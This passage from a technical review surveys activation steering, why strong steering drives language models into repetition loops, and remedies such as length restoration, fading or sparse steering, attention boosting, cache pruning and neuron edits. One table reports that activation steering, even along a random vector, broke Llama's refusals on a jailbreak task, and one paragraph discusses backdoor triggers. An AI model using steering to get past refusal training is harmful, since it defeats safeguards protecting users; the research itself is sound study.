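In the same experiment, the degeneracy probe's scores suggested that strong steering in the middle layers worked from every starting passage, but the judge rated most of the strongly steered text as broken.

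The probe and the vectors came from largely the same passages, so steering along a vector moves the activations towards the side that the probe scores as good. Adding c·v to an activation changes a linear probe's weighted sum by c·(w·v), whatever the text. If w·v is negative, a large enough c gives any passage a good score. Rereading the finished text without steering would remove this direct effect, but the probe could still be wrong, because strongly steered text may resemble neither Conrad nor the failures in the training data. The judge read only the words, so steering couldn't directly affect its judgement.

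A probe's score therefore can't show whether an intervention designed to lower that score has worked. LiSeCo had a milder form of this problem, since its probe scores always landed in the target range but the text often didn't match. When Wei and colleagues chose their calm and storm vectors, they also had a language model rate each setting's output for coherence from 1 to 5, because the storm probe could have misclassified garbled text as a hurricane.

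### From a push to a loop

The usual explanation of how steering leads to repetition has several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven. The first is simple geometry. Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation:

|h + c·v|² = |h|² + 2c(h·v) + c²|v|²

If the push is half as long as the activation and at right angles to it, the result is 12% longer and points 27 degrees away from the original. Typhoon's push was about this size at its strongest setting. By the same calculation, its weakest setting would turn the activation only 3 degrees and barely change its length. A push of fixed size has less effect on a longer activation. This is probably why Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, needed strengths of 5 to 25 to change the tense of verbs in Llama-3.1-8B but 100 to 250 in Qwen-2.5-7B, whose activations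 are generally longer.

The later layers then have to process an activation unlike those they received in training. In-Distribution Steering, the method of Vogels and colleagues, limits the push for this reason. That unfamiliar activations cause the damage is plausible but hard to test on its own. The effect on the model's predictions is easier to measure. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, compared the next-token probabilities of steered and unsteered models using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

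D = Σ p ln(p / q)

Here p and q are the probabilities the two models give to each token, and D is zero if they agree completely. On Llama-3.1-8B, D was about 19, which means that tokens drawn from one distribution were typically more than 100 million times less likely under the other.

Most of this gap came from the part of the vector along the model's most sensitive directions. When Azizi and colleagues removed that part, which made up only 2.6% of the vector's squared length, the gap shrank to between a third and a quarter of its size. How far an activation moves is therefore a poor guide to how much the move disturbs the output.

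The next step, from disturbed predictions to repetition, is the least certain. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) suggests that steering suppresses the continuations the model would have favoured, so the model repeats itself instead. The paper takes this idea from an earlier experiment that steered a Llama model towards the Eiffel Tower, and doesn't test it.

A simpler possibility is that steering favours the same few words at every step. At the last layer, a fixed vector raises a given token's rating by roughly the same amount in every context, just as subtracting the toxicity probe's weights lowered the ratings of swear words. Suppose a token's rating is 6 points below the leading token's, and each unit of steering strength raises it by one point relative to the leading token. Counting only these two tokens, its probability is 0.2% without steering, 12% at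 strength 4, 50% at strength 6 and 88% at strength 8. At strength 8, the token gets the same boost at the next step, so the model will probably choose it again. This would also explain why text can collapse suddenly as the strength rises.

The repeated words fit this second explanation. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered Gemma-2-2B with a feature associated with mathematical reasoning, and at a high constant strength the model wrote "Since Since Since". When applied more gently, the same feature helped about as much as adding the word "Since" to the prompt, so it seems to promote that word in particular. However, neither explanation has been tested directly, and both could be partly right. Most vectors are also added at a middle layer, where their effect on a token's rating depends on the context.

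Once repeated text is in the context, it makes further repetition more likely. This is the best-supported step, although the evidence described earlier comes from unsteered models. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains*, attribute such loops to induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. Steering also alters the keys and values that later layers store for each steered token, so its effects can build up even without repetition. In tests by Azizi and colleagues, the gap between steered and unsteered predictions roughly doubled over the text on Qwen2.5-7B and grew 3.8-fold over 100 tokens on Mistral-7B.

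Models can sometimes resist steering while it is still being applied. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off their task and found that some interrupted themselves with remarks like "wait, that's not right" and returned to it. Llama-3.3-70B did this in 3.8% of cases, and smaller models did it less often. However, recovering from an irrelevant subject, as these models did, is probably easier than escaping a repetitive loop.

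### When the text collapses

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, a study on the ICML 2026 conference website, systematically examines when steering breaks open-ended text. Contrastive activation addition, the standard form of difference-of-means steering, averages over many pairs of contrasting examples. The study applies it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for seven behaviours relevant to alignment, and distinguishes repetition collapse, in which the text repeats itself, from truncation collapse, in which it breaks off early.

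Collapse was abrupt under some conditions, and when it happened depended on the behaviour being steered and the direction of steering as well as the strength. For example, a strength that is safe for making a model more likely to refuse may not be safe for making it less likely to refuse. A single strength limit for a model would therefore be too strict for some vectors and too loose for others.

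Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reaches a similar conclusion for four models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Raj looked for the steering strength that changed a behaviour most without lowering accuracy on three multiple-choice tests by more than a set limit, and found that the usable range depended on the model, the behaviour, the direction and the layer. On new questions, only 37.5% of the settings chosen with a limit of one percentage point still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% of those chosen with a limit of three points.

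Steering can make a model invent facts before it starts repeating words. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries that 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families wrote of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They added each steering vector at up to five times its original size in either direction. Beyond twice the original size, quality fell substantially in every model. The models first invented facts that fit the steering direction, and at still higher strengths they repeated words associated with it.

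Sentiment steering produced invented facts more often than readability steering did. A summary can be simplified without changing the facts, but a cheerful summary of a grim article needs positive details that the article may not contain. This first stage is also harder to detect because tests for repetition don't catch false claims in fluent summaries.

Toxicity steering did the most damage. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the quality of the summaries dropped sharply once the steering strength exceeded 1, but toxic text appeared only at 2 or more. Braun and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training counteracts the steering until it is strong enough to move the activations outside their normal range. The model then often repeated toxic keywords in a loop. Larger models stayed coherent at strengths that badly damaged smaller ones.

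The effect of steering also depends on which tokens are steered. Klerings and colleagues found that the same vector, applied at different tokens, could change the tense of a sentence, do nothing or break the text. In one example, the model had to repeat "It is snowing." Steering towards the past tense just before the verb gave "It was snowing." Steering at every step of the answer produced text that began "It was a day". Late or prolonged steering tended to change the subject or break the text, but they examined only three examples per task by hand.

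In the Typhoon runs, steering did harm even when it was not extreme. The judge flagged 65% of passages with a single steered candidate and 58% with adaptive steering, compared with 50% without steering and 44% with prompting alone. Drift was common under all four methods. Incoherence rose most with the single steered candidate, and assistant behaviour appeared almost exclusively in steered runs. This is odd, because the vectors pointed only towards calm or storm. It suggests that steering made the model less likely to stay in its role as narrator.

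Wei and colleagues had already screened these settings for coherence. The eight they used averaged 3.5 out of 5, compared with 4.91 for Conrad's own paragraphs. But they tested single continuations, and in a full run each flawed passage becomes context for the next. A steering strength that seems tolerable for one passage may be too high for a story of several hundred passages.

### Restoring the length

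An obvious remedy is to undo part of the geometric change. After adding the vector, the system shrinks or stretches the result to the activation's original length:

h″ = h′ · |h| / |h′|

This keeps the new direction and discards the change in length. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested the underlying assumption that length carries no information about the concept by training probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models. Probes given only an activation's direction did almost as well as probes given the whole activation, while probes given only its length did little better than guessing.

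The length of the activations still affected how well the steered models worked. Aparin and Gaintseva steered strongly, turning every activation until its cosine similarity with the concept direction reached 0.7, and then varied the length. Making the activations 20% longer than the originals gave the lowest perplexity in every test at this strength. Perplexity was up to 1.8 times lower than with the original length, and steering's effect on the concept barely changed.

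The reason may be that restoring the length shrinks everything else in the activation. Suppose an activation has length 1 and is at right angles to the concept direction. Turning it to a similarity of 0.7 with that direction, while keeping its length at 1, leaves √(1 − 0.7²) = 0.71 for all its other content, such as the subject and grammar of the sentence. At a length of 1.2, 0.86 is left. Plain addition leaves the other content intact, but the activation grows to a length of 1.4. Aparin and Gaintseva similarly suggest that a strongly steered activation needs extra length to hold both the concept and its context. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia passages, which shows how well the steered models predicted ordinary prose, so their results don't show how often the models fell into loops.

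### Steering fewer tokens

Another approach is to push less often, or to let the push fade. Xie reduces the strength with each token:

αₜ = α · (1 / (1 + ωt))ᵏ

Here t counts the generated tokens from zero, and ω and k control how fast the push fades. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength is 400 at the first token, 119 at the second, 50 at the third and about 3 at the ninth. The method also restores each activation's length. In Xie's tests, slower fading (k = 1 or 2) gave lower accuracy on mathematics problems than k = 3 or 4.

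Gemma-2-2B answered 5.8% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems correctly without steering and 18.9% with the fading push. Adding "Since" to the prompt gave 18.4%, so the push may have done little more than determine the first word. Xie reports accuracy but not how often the text looped. The push would also be almost gone hundreds of tokens into an answer, so preventing loops that begin that late would require starting the schedule when a probe triggers an alarm.

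Eshraghi and colleagues instead steer each token with a set probability. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2 2B to write less toxic text or to express fear or sadness. On Llama, steering half the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering every token. For the emotions, they had to steer about 70% of the tokens to get at least 75% of the full effect. On Gemma, both perplexity and repetition rose with the share of tokens steered, so skipping tokens made the text more fluent.

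They also tried steering only the opening of each text. This resembles the remedy proposed in the collapse study, which found that steering only the early tokens reduced collapse and preserved the intended effect. The table shows results on Gemma. Its last two columns give the fall in the toxicity score and the rise in the probability that a classifier assigns to fear.

| Tokens steered | Share of all tokens | Fall in toxicity | Rise in fear |
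|---|---|---|---|
| Each with a 90% chance | 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |
| Each with a 50% chance | 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| Each with a 30% chance | 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| First 64, in 90% of texts | 53% | 0.232 | 0.135 |
| First 32, in 90% of texts | 27% | 0.230 | 0.070 |

Steering only the first 32 tokens was nearly enough to control toxicity, perhaps because text that starts politely tends to stay polite, but it was far from enough to control fear. It is unclear whether early steering could prevent drift or loops, since a story can begin well and go wrong much later.

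Steering fewer tokens also has a drawback, since the system may have to steer those tokens more strongly. Eshraghi and colleagues found that the best strength rose as the share of steered tokens fell.

### Penalising repetition

A repetition penalty acts on the output instead of the activations, lowering the score of every token that has already appeared. This makes loops less likely whatever their cause. Eshraghi and colleagues combined a mild penalty with length restoration and a cap on how far the activation can move along the steering vector. On Gemma, the three together cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third of its previous level. They were tested only together, so their separate contributions are unknown, but the penalty acts most directly on repetition and may account for much of that drop.

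The penalty does not correct the activations that steering disturbs. Wei and colleagues used one in all their runs, with a stronger setting than Eshraghi's (1.2 instead of 1.1), but steering still made the story less coherent, and some passages repeated a single word dozens of times. A penalty also discourages repetition that the text needs, which is how the frequency penalty halved a model's accuracy on mathematics. In a novella whose captain appears on nearly every page, it makes his name harder to write correctly each time, which may be one source of misspellings like "MacWhirre".

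## How well is output quality preserved?

Reducing repetition can make a text worse, even when a simple count of repeated words shows an improvement. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) raised the repetition penalty to 1.30 on Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, and asked it for a program in Rust. In 22 of 30 attempts, the model wrote until it reached the length limit, and its syntax got steadily worse. It had already used the command "writeln!", so the penalty pushed it towards "writable!", which doesn't exist in Rust. The same setting turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus".

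### What each measure can miss

Perplexity is a common measure of quality in this literature. It is the exponential of the average surprise per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens and pₜ is the probability that the scoring model assigns to token t. If every token in a loop has a probability of 0.99, the perplexity is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. Prose that averages 3 nats of surprise per token (a nat is the unit of −ln p) has a perplexity of e³, or about 20. If that prose falls into the loop halfway through, the whole text has a perplexity of about 4.5, a much "better" score than if it had never looped.

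Several of the studies above report perplexity on human-written text, which avoids this problem but doesn't detect loops either. *FOCUS & RePAIR* compares ten ways of retraining a Llama model after removing some of its weights. The five versions with the highest perplexity all looped less than the five with the lowest. Accuracy on standard tests ranged only from 60.0% to 61.4%, while the share of continuations that looped ranged from 0.5% to 7.8%.

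Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage to a model's written answers, as Harabor, Ye and colleagues found in *Ghost Hunt*. These tests typically compare the probabilities of a few possible answers, so a model can score well and still become incoherent fifty tokens into a paragraph. Tests of mathematics and instruction following, like those Lu and colleagues used for activation capping, are more informative because the model has to write something.

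Direct counts of loops depend on the detector. Lazaridis and colleagues' detector flags a response as looping if it ends with the same 5 to 40 tokens at least three times in a row, or contains four consecutive lines with the same content. In a blinded human check of 81 responses, 88% of those it flagged were real loops, and it caught 82% of the real loops. On another set of 400 responses, it flagged 74 and a second detector flagged 181, so loop rates from different studies are hard to compare. Less repetition isn't always better. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, 2.6% of three-token sequences in the human-written reference text were repeats, compared with 2.2% for the least repetitive model.

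A model can also pass a narrow test when its fault has only changed form. The LessWrong post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* describes models trained to refuse whenever a prompt contains a trigger phrase. The usual measure of a repair counts a reworded refusal as a success and ignores whether the model is still useful on normal prompts. Similarly, a loop detector may pass a model that keeps restating one thought in new words. *SteeringControl* (2025) addresses a related gap by measuring how steering one behaviour, such as bias, unintentionally changes others.

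LLM judges can assess meaning, but their reliability may vary by question. De Negri's judge, for example, recognised loops more reliably than it located their start. Judges are also a weak test of rare failures. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, one training method cut the share of looping continuations from 7.3% to 1.7%, but a judge comparing it with the standard method preferred each method's texts 40.1% of the time. Even if the judge had rejected every loop, that result would have shifted by only about six points.

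Human ratings need checks as well. The Typhoon ratings of storminess came from one artist, so they can't show whether other readers would agree.

### LiSeCo's perplexity results

Cheng and Amo Alonso measured the quality of LiSeCo's text by its perplexity under Qwen-2.5-3B. They chose a model outside the three families they steered because language models tend to give better scores to their own output. Half of the toxicity and sentiment prompts had led to acceptable text without steering, so the tests also show whether LiSeCo leaves such text alone. The tests used 500 prompts per model for sentiment, but only 160 to 186 for toxicity.

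On prompts that would have led to unwanted text without steering, LiSeCo's text was about as predictable, as measured by perplexity, as the unsteered text. Cheng and Amo Alonso compared LiSeCo with Activation Addition (Turner's method), Linear-AcT, and prompting an instruction-tuned version of each model, using the best setting they found for each. For negative sentiment, LiSeCo did better than every method except Linear-AcT on both sentiment and perplexity. For switching to Spanish, it had the lowest perplexity and nearly perfect success. For toxicity, it was competitive with the other methods but not clearly ahead.

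On prompts that would have produced acceptable text without steering, LiSeCo usually did not intervene, and both perplexity and the steered attribute stayed close to their original levels. Some of the other methods worsened perplexity or the attribute. These results are good evidence for using the smallest intervention that meets the target, and they fit the Typhoon tests, where text quality fell steadily as steering got stronger.

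These results are weak evidence about degenerate text, though. All the methods ran with a repetition penalty of 1.2 and stopped after at most 100 tokens. The penalty suppresses loops whatever the steering does, and the loops in De Negri's data typically began long after the 100th token. Perplexity would also miss the invented facts that Braun and colleagues found in steered summaries, since a false sentence can be fluent. Cheng and Amo Alonso leave benchmark performance to future work, so it is unknown whether a model steered with LiSeCo reasons or follows instructions as well as before.

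### Strengthening the instruction

Prompting the model to write good text is an alternative to using a probe, and in the Typhoon runs prompting alone produced the lowest share of degenerate passages. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) presents InstaBoost, which aims to strengthen the effect of an instruction at the start of the context by changing how much the model attends to it.

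Each attention head gives every earlier token a score, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. InstaBoost adds a constant B to the scores of the instruction's tokens, in every head and at every layer. If the instruction would have received a share a of the attention, its new share is

a′ = M·a / (M·a + 1 − a), where M = e^B

With a = 10%, M = 5 raises the share to 36% and M = 19 raises it to 68%. The rest of the context gets correspondingly less.

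Guardieiro and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 15 tasks. The table shows average success rates by task type, with the best of several activation-steering methods for each type. Success on a jailbreak task means the model complied with a harmful request.

| Type of task | No instruction | Instruction only | Best activation steering | InstaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI persona | 16.0% | 86.0% | 58.5% | 92.5% |
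| Emotion | 4.3% | 69.3% | 52.7% | 88.0% |
| Jailbreak | 0.6% | 0.0% | 82.5% | 59.4% |
| Question answering | 59.0% | 62.5% | 59.0% | 62.5% |
| Toxicity | 5.0% | 64.0% | 48.0% | 62.0% |

InstaBoost did considerably better than the plain instruction on emotion and jailbreaks, but not on toxicity or question answering. The instruction alone was enough to reduce toxicity in this test, and it beat every activation-steering method. Activation steering did better only on jailbreaks, where the best vector was a random one. That suggests steering worked by disrupting the model's refusals in general, without needing a direction that represented compliance.

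An LLM judge also rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency and for relevance to the question. Difference-of-means steering towards sadness gave a readable answer about art at a strength of 0.4, but at 0.6 the answer degenerated into phrases such as "a sense of loss that is a sense of grief". The attention method SpotLight guarantees the instruction a minimum share of attention. At a high setting, its text stayed grammatical, but the model talked about its sadness and ignored the question, which a fluency score alone would not have caught. InstaBoost, the other attention method, lost only a little fluency and relevance as its strength rose.

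Guardieiro and colleagues argue that the difference arises because adding a vector can produce activations the model has never had, while shifting attention only changes how the model mixes information already in the context. They chose each method's settings to maximise success while keeping average fluency at 1 or more, so the successes counted in the table may include flawed text.

Too large a boost leaves too little attention for the rest of the context, including details the model needs for its answer. Guardieiro and colleagues tested only behaviours that a short instruction can describe, and they didn't measure how often the text looped. The method could help with loops if *Circular Reasoning* is right that they persist because the model attends mainly to recent copies of the repeated text. In the example above, M = 5 would cut the share of attention going to such copies from, say,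 60% to 43%. It is not known whether that is enough to break a loop.

### Deleting the loop from the cache

*LoopGuard* acts directly on the repeated text. When it detects a loop, it rebuilds the cache, which stores the model's keys and values for earlier tokens. The rebuilt cache keeps the first 32 tokens (which usually contain the instruction), an evenly spaced sample of the older text, and recent tokens that are not part of the repetition. If the loop soon returns, *LoopGuard* keeps even less of the recent text.

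The main tests used two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, on two tasks designed to cause loops. In one, the model writes long structured lists of data. In the other, it repeatedly drafts, corrects and expands a text. The models always chose the most likely token and generated at most 2,500 tokens. The guard reduced the share of runs that looped from between 93.5% and 100% to between 1.3% and 2.7%, and the average length fell from about 2,400 or 2,500 tokens to about 1,400.

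The timing of the deletion mattered. A version that pruned the cache all the time intervened an average of 12.5 times per text, and 80% of its runs still looped. The full version looped in 1.3% of runs, but it still needed an average of 4.8 interventions per text.

The headline figures probably overstate how well the method works. The benchmark defines a loop partly by two of the guard's own warning signs, a low share of distinct words and unusually compressible text, with the same thresholds. The guard therefore acts on the same quantities that determine its score, much as the Typhoon vectors improved the score of a probe trained on the same passages. A run also counts as a loop only if it has at least 2,480 tokens, so one that repeats itself but stops sooner would pass. The paper doesn't report whether the finished lists and stories were correct or complete. Because the guard edits the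 cache, repetitions the model has already written stay in the output unless something else removes them.

The paper does test LoopGuard on one ordinary task, answering questions that require combining facts from several documents. The score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, was 53.6 with LoopGuard and 50.5 with the full cache. Two standard methods for saving cache memory scored 33.7 and 21.1, so cutting the cache carelessly sharply lowers the score. But the answers are short, so this result doesn't show how LoopGuard would affect a long text with useful repetition, such as a table. LoopGuard can also miss text that repeats the same idea in different words.

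### Editing a few neurons

Lazaridis and colleagues permanently changed some of the model's weights, so nothing has to monitor the text. They studied the Gemma 4 family, which often loops when asked for a long list of facts. When the smallest model, E2B, listed the 88 constellations, the first 47 entries were mostly right, and the remaining 41 were all "Volans".

To find the neurons involved in looping, they recorded a looping response from each model and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the next repeated token. They then edited the highest-ranked neurons and generated complete responses to see which edits prevented loops. In E2B, the repeated token was most visible at layers 13 to 15, but the best single edit was to a neuron at layer 10, so the best layer for detecting a loop again differed from the best layer for preventing it. In 26B, the largest mixture-of-experts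 model, they switched off three of the 3,840 experts, which are blocks of the network that the model uses selectively.

Reversing the output of one neuron in E2B eliminated all 13 loops from the 128 responses used to choose the edit. But on 96 new responses, it reduced loops only from 6 to 4, removing five and causing three. The table shows the edits that Lazaridis and colleagues finally selected, also tested on 96 new responses per model.

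| Model | Edit | Loops before | Loops after | Required list items before | Required list items after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 | 1 | 80% | 70% |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 | 2 | 88% | 89% |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 | 3 | 91% | 91% |
| 26B | 3 experts | 9 | 6 | 99% | 99% |

The E4B result is the most convincing because the edit beat all five random edits of the same size and the model's lists were as complete as before. The E2B edit reduced loops, but the answers left out more items and ended naturally less often. The change in 26B could easily be due to chance. Every loop occurred on a reworded version of a prompt used to choose the edits, and the two entirely new prompts caused no loops before or after the edits. The edits may therefore do little for other kinds of text.

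Scores on five benchmarks changed by between −0.9 and +2.0 percentage points. On three more benchmarks, which were not used to choose the edits, the changes ranged from −3.4 to +4.0 points. None of the changes on these three was statistically detectable, but with 500 questions per benchmark, a real loss of a few points could go undetected.

At longer limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the two larger models developed a different problem, which Lazaridis and colleagues call doom looping. The edit removed the literal repetition, but the model still can't recall a fact, such as the title of a television episode, and it generates thousands of tokens guessing, rejecting its guesses and starting over. One response reads, "I am looping. Let me just list the titles correctly". The detector often misses these loops because the wording keeps changing.

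A comparison on Qwen3.5-4B shows even more clearly that a response can stop looping and still not finish. Editing 100 neurons reduced looping responses from 181 to 104 out of 400. A training method called Final Token Preference Optimization, which teaches the model to prefer other tokens where loops begin, reduced them to zero. Yet 113 of the 181 responses that had looped still ran to the length limit after this training. Longer training also made the model sharply worse on six of seven capability tests, so early stopping was essential.

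### Loops as a sign of poor learning

If a model loops because it can't find the next step, making repetition less likely doesn't fix the cause. Pipis and colleagues argue that errors in learning are a key cause of loops in reasoning models. Part of their evidence is that OpenThinker3-1.5B loops more than its teacher, as described earlier, whereas a student that had learned perfectly would loop no more than the teacher. Smaller models also looped more than larger ones from the same family. When OpenThinker3-1.5B always chose the most likely token, it looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. In one case, they gave the teacher the student's working up to just before the final loop. The teacher made progress from there, so the context alone had not forced the loop.

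They explain how such errors could cause loops with a simple model. Suppose the training data moves forward with probability 0.7 and goes back to the start with probability 0.3. Going back is easy to learn, but moving forward requires choosing the right one of five paths. A student that can't tell the paths apart will spread the 0.7 evenly, giving each path

0.7 / 5 = 0.14

Going back is now the most likely single action, although the training data favoured moving forward. A student that always takes the most likely action returns to the start every time. Small transformers trained on a version of this task behaved similarly. They reached the goal only 5% of the time, compared with 20% for picking a path at random.

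Raising the temperature makes the student's choices more random, which breaks the loop because the student sometimes picks one of the paths. But it still hasn't learned which path is right. In a version of the task that allowed some exploration, students at temperature 1 took 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. They reached the goal 72% of the time, while the teacher almost always reached it. Real small models also gave overly long answers after most of their loops had disappeared.

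Temperature works much better when the errors are small. In a second task, all the paths were equally good at first, but the students slightly preferred one or two of them and kept that preference on later visits. Always taking the most likely path led to loops and 44% accuracy. With some randomness, accuracy rose to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the solutions were as short as the teacher's. Training on examples that favoured paths not yet tried eliminated the loops even without randomness.

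These tasks are far simpler than real reasoning, and Pipis and colleagues say that other causes probably contribute. But the same limit should apply to steering. Steering a model away from repetition can help when it has learned several good next steps but keeps repeating one of them, though it helps much less when the model hasn't learned the next step, as the doom loops in Gemma suggest.

### Retraining pruned models

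Pruning, which removes part of a model to make it smaller and faster, can damage what the model has learned. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, the unpruned Llama model looped in 5.9% of its continuations when sampling and 26.6% when always choosing the most likely token. After pruning and ordinary retraining, those rates rose to 12–15% and about 63%.

One experiment in the paper suggests that changing two tokens can prevent many loops. The researchers found where each loop started in the unpruned model's text, replaced the loop's first two tokens with other likely choices, and let the model continue. The loop rate fell from 5.9% to 0.7% with sampling and from 26.6% to 10.8% without it. A running system couldn't copy this directly, because the researchers used the later text to locate the start of each loop. De Negri's early-warning probes don't need the later text, but their first alarm is typically more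 than a hundred tokens away from the start of the loop, so they couldn't identify which two tokens to replace.

A model leaves a repetitive loop only by sampling a token that breaks the pattern. If each step continues the loop with probability 0.9, the chance of still being in it after 20 tokens is 12%. If the probability is 0.99, the chance is 82%. Nucleus sampling with a cut-off of 0.9 makes escape harder, because any token with a probability of at least 0.9 becomes the only one the model can sample. Training therefore has to keep good alternatives likely enough to be chosen.

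The paper proposes two training methods for this, FOCUS and RePAIR, which are applied after pruning and change nothing during text generation. FOCUS modifies distillation, which trains the pruned model to match the original model's token probabilities. Ordinary distillation does little to stop the pruned model from giving some probability to tokens that were very unlikely under the original, and those tokens can start a loop. FOCUS puts more weight on tokens to which the original gave a very high or very low probability.

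RePAIR uses pairs of continuations that split where a loop starts. The bad one is the pruned model's loop, and the good one is a new continuation from the original model. The training loss is

max(0, m + ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻)

where ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ are the average surprise per token of the good and bad continuations. The loss reaches zero once the good continuation is less surprising than the bad one by at least the margin m. About 4,000 pairs were enough to get most of the benefit.

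For Llama-3.1-8B with a quarter of its width removed, the loop rate was 7.3% with ordinary distillation, 1.7% with FOCUS and 0.6% with both methods. Accuracy on standard tests was 60.4%, 60.0% and 60.9% respectively, and perplexity rose slightly, from 21.7 to 22.3 and 23.1. The LLM judge that rated FOCUS and ordinary distillation equally preferred the combination to FOCUS alone, by 41% to 36%. The combination may therefore improve quality, but by much less than the drop in loops suggests. The continuations were only 100 tokens long. The method also needs the original model and a round of training, so it is useful only to someone building a pruned model.

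### The methods compared

The effects in this table come from different models, texts and definitions of failure, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Method | Effect | Measured quality | Cost | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSeCo, Cheng and Amo Alonso | Fewer toxic and negative continuations | Perplexity close to unsteered text | Labelled examples and a probe for each steered layer | Benchmarks; texts over 100 tokens |
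| Redrawing flagged passages, Wei and colleagues | 14.6 points more clean passages | Verdicts of an LLM judge | Up to eight attempts per passage | Tasks other than the story |
| InstaBoost, Guardieiro and colleagues | Success on emotion tasks up from 69% to 88% | Small loss of fluency and relevance | A search for the right strength | Loop rates |
| Cache pruning, *LoopGuard* | Loops down from 93.5–100% to 1.3–2.7% | No loss on questions with short answers | Constant monitoring and several interventions per text | Correctness of the long outputs |
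| Three-neuron edit of E4B, Lazaridis and colleagues | Loops down from 18 to 2 in 96 responses | Lists as complete as before; little change on benchmarks | A search for each model, then none | Loops on tasks other than lists |
| FOCUS with RePAIR, *FOCUS & RePAIR* | Loops down from 7.3% to 0.6% | Similar accuracy; slightly higher perplexity | Retraining with the original model | Continuations over 100 tokens |
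| Higher temperature, Pipis and colleagues | Most loops removed | Small models' answers still longer than the teacher's | Extra tokens in those longer answers | Fluency of the text |
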